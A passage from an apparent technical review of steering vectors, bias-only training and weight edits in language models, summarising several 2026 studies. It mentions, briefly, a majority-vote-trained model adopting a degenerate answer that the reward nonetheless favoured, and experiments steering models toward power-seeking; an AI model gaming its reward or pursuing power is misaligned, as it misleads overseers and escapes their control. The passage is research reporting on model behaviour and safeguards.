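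In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and had a weaker effect. Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps, because it stays active after the first word. If a bias mainly changes how answers begin, a fixed opening word may be a simpler solution.

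#### A vector that works through the next MLP

The vector in the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked differently. It favoured words about the process of solving a problem, replacing "solution" with "calculations", for example, which may discourage the model from stopping too early. It also favoured line breaks and the markers that begin Python comments.

Sinii and colleagues tested how the last layer uses this vector by adding it after the attention block and, separately, to the input of one attention projection at a time. Changing the queries or keys of any single head made little difference. Adding the vector both after attention and to the values of one particular head restored its full effect. A constant shift in a head's values passes through attention unchanged, so most of the benefit came from a constant that reached the MLP rather than from changes in where the model attended.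 No single head explained the effect in Llama.

#### Moving a trained bias to a related model

Trained vectors can keep part of their benefit when moved to another model. Sinii and colleagues transferred full sets of vectors between models of the same size and family, and measured the gain as a share of what the receiving model's own vectors achieved. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of that gain, but transfer in the other direction gave only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct worse. An engineer who updates a folded model can try copying the old bias, but should test it before relying on it.

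### Training biases without correct answers

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained the `down_proj` biases directly, so they needed no folding step. They also needed no answer key. The model generated 32 to 64 answers to each problem, and they treated the most common one as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received −1.

Majority voting works as a reward if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Vakada and colleagues prove that with $K$ possible answers and a lead of $\Delta$ in probability over the likeliest wrong one, a vote among $G$ independent answers fails with probability at most

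$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}.$$

With two possible answers, a lead of 0.4 and 64 votes, the bound is about 0.6%. If the most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes the vote pick that wrong answer more consistently.

The biases contain 100,352 numbers across 28 layers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after 200 training steps:

| What was trained | Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
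| Nothing | None | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Biases | Majority vote | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Biases | Correct answers | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Whole model | Majority vote | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Whole model | Correct answers | 87.9% | 85.1% |

The biases did about as well when trained without correct answers as with them. But the models were trained and tested on the same 500 problems, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The fully fine-tuned model trained on correct answers had the most opportunity to memorise them, so its lead may overstate the limits of training only constant biases.

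A test on 4,500 other MATH problems is better evidence. With the trained biases fixed, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Those problems resemble the training set, so the result doesn't show how the biases affect other kinds of requests.

Voting without training brought Qwen2.5 7B to 73.4% on MATH-500. Training added only about three points over voting, but the trained model generates one answer per question instead of dozens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training added 14 points over voting.

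#### Gains outside mathematics

The method also raised scores on three benchmarks with images, by 3.8 to 5.9 points, and on one with audio, by 3.5 points. About two thirds of the audio gain came from questions about how many words contain a certain kind of sound. The gain on the other questions was 1.4 points, which Vakada and colleagues consider within random variation. On one image benchmark, the trained model gave an age difference of 0 for all 49 pairs of people. A majority vote can reward such a habit because the answers aren't checked against an outside source.

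#### Choosing a layer to train

Vakada and colleagues also propose a quick way to predict which layer's bias will train well. For layer $\ell$, they compute the squared length of the gradient for its bias:

$$E_\ell = \lVert \nabla_{b_\ell} J \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. For a sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$, one step improves $J$ by at least $\eta E_\ell/2$. They measured $E_\ell$ for nine layers on 16 problems, then trained each layer's bias separately. The ranking by $E_\ell$ closely matched the ranking by final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92. The guarantee covers only one small step, and nine layers is a small sample, but the check costs far less than training every layer.

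Training took less than five hours on one GH200 GPU, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for full tuning. Extracting a vector takes even less compute, because the model only has to process example prompts.

#### Different vectors, similar results

Two biases can produce similar behaviour without pointing in similar directions. Vakada and colleagues compared their bias for Qwen2.5 7B with one trained on 40,000 problems with known answers, using the earlier method of Sinii and colleagues. In a matched test on MATH-500, their bias scored 72.0% and the other scored 75.6%. Both biases corrected the same 129 mistakes, and another 43 were corrected by only one of the two. Their overall cosine similarity was 0.17. A low similarity between an extracted vector and a trained bias would therefore be weak evidence that the extracted vector works badly.

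### Edits that respond to the input

An edit to the weights can give each token a different correction. If full fine-tuning changes a token's stream by $\delta(h)$, the constant with the smallest mean squared error is the average change, and the error that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta(h) - \mathbb{E}[\delta(h)]\rVert^2.$$

A constant can therefore replace fine-tuning closely when all tokens need about the same change.

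Adila and colleagues prove a related limit for adapters that do respond to the input. Changing the MLP's output weights can alter the MLP's output $F(x)$ but not the incoming stream $x$. A linear adapter placed after the layer receives only the sum $x + F(x)$, so it generally can't change the two terms separately, but using both kinds of edit together can.

Suppose $x$ is a single number, the MLP's output $F(x)$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the layer outputs $x + F(x)$. The layer turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −1. Changing the weights to double the MLP's output would give 3 and −1. The constant that best approximates this change adds 0.5 to the layer's output, giving 2.5 and −0.5. The best linear adapter multiplies the layer's output by 1.4, giving 2.8 and −1.4, which is closer but still doesn't match the weight change.

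#### Trained adapters

Whether an adapter that responds to the input beats a fixed vector depends on the model. Adila and colleagues used supervised learning to train one vector per layer on six reasoning and language tasks. They compared these vectors with rank-1 adapters, which add a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the residual stream. In Gemma 3 1B, the vectors were on average 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning, and the adapters were 1.5 points behind. In Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors were slightly ahead of the adapters. In two larger models, the adapters led by a point or less. Rank-8 adapters came within a point of full fine-tuning in all four models.

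Adapters can also be harder to train. Vakada and colleagues tested rank-1 adapters with as many parameters in total as their biases. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the adapters' accuracy peaked at 71.9% on average but fell to 61.6% by the end of training, and it varied widely between runs. The biases ended at 79.5%. The drop may have happened because the training had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters successfully with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't always cause this problem.

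#### Turning a steering vector into weight changes

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from an extracted steering vector but use it to change weights instead of adding a constant. The method edits the output weights of selected attention heads and MLP neurons. For a head with output weights $W_i$, input $h_i$ and steering direction $\hat v$ of length one, the edited output is

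$$W_i h_i + \lambda_i\,\hat v\,(\hat k_i\cdot h_i), \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^\top \hat v}{\lVert W_i^\top \hat v\rVert}.$$

Since $\hat k_i\cdot h_i$ is proportional to what the head already writes along $\hat v$, the edit strengthens or weakens that contribution. If the edit increases it by half, a token for which the head writes 2 units will get 3, and a token for which it writes 0 will still get 0. A bias would add the same amount for both tokens.

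The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on the cosine similarity between the head's average output and $\hat v$. Heads with low similarity stay unchanged, and heads whose outputs usually point against $\hat v$ get a negative $\lambda_i$. The edit needs no gradient training and adds no parameters, so it also works on a bias-free model without a configuration change.

Sun and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 7B Chat refuse harmful requests written to bypass its safeguards. They measured its side effects as mean accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions:

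| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Inference-Time Intervention, applied to answers | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Steer2Edit with each head's average input in place of $\hat k_i$ | 87.9% | 21.8% |

The last row is the closest to a bias because its edit depends much less on the input. It kept almost all refusals but did more damage elsewhere. In a similar test on truthfulness, the same change cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on other tasks from 62.7% to 25.3%, but made almost no difference in Gemma 2 2B. The variant wasn't exactly constant, and its strength may have been too high, so these results give only a rough estimate of the damage a constant edit does.

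Steer2Edit also did better than rank-1 LoRA adapters, which had almost no effect when trained on the same small set of examples. Sun and colleagues did not include a trained bias in the comparison.

### Has anyone compared the two directly?

None of these studies compares an extracted vector folded into a bias with a bias trained in place for the same task. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes steering as a change to a layer's bias and tests both mean-difference and trained vectors on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with tasks such as power-seeking and bringing a given topic into an answer.

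Xu and colleagues varied each edit's strength and measured preference and utility. Preference is how much more likely the model is to give an answer that shows the target behaviour than a matched answer that shows the opposite. Utility is how likely it is to give either answer, which serves as a measure of whether it can still produce sensible text.

The curves had similar shapes for extracted vectors, trained vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes. Preference rose almost linearly at low strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew. A trained vector therefore still needs a carefully chosen strength. But the curves could still differ in height, so this result doesn't show whether a trained bias gives more of the behaviour for the same loss of utility.
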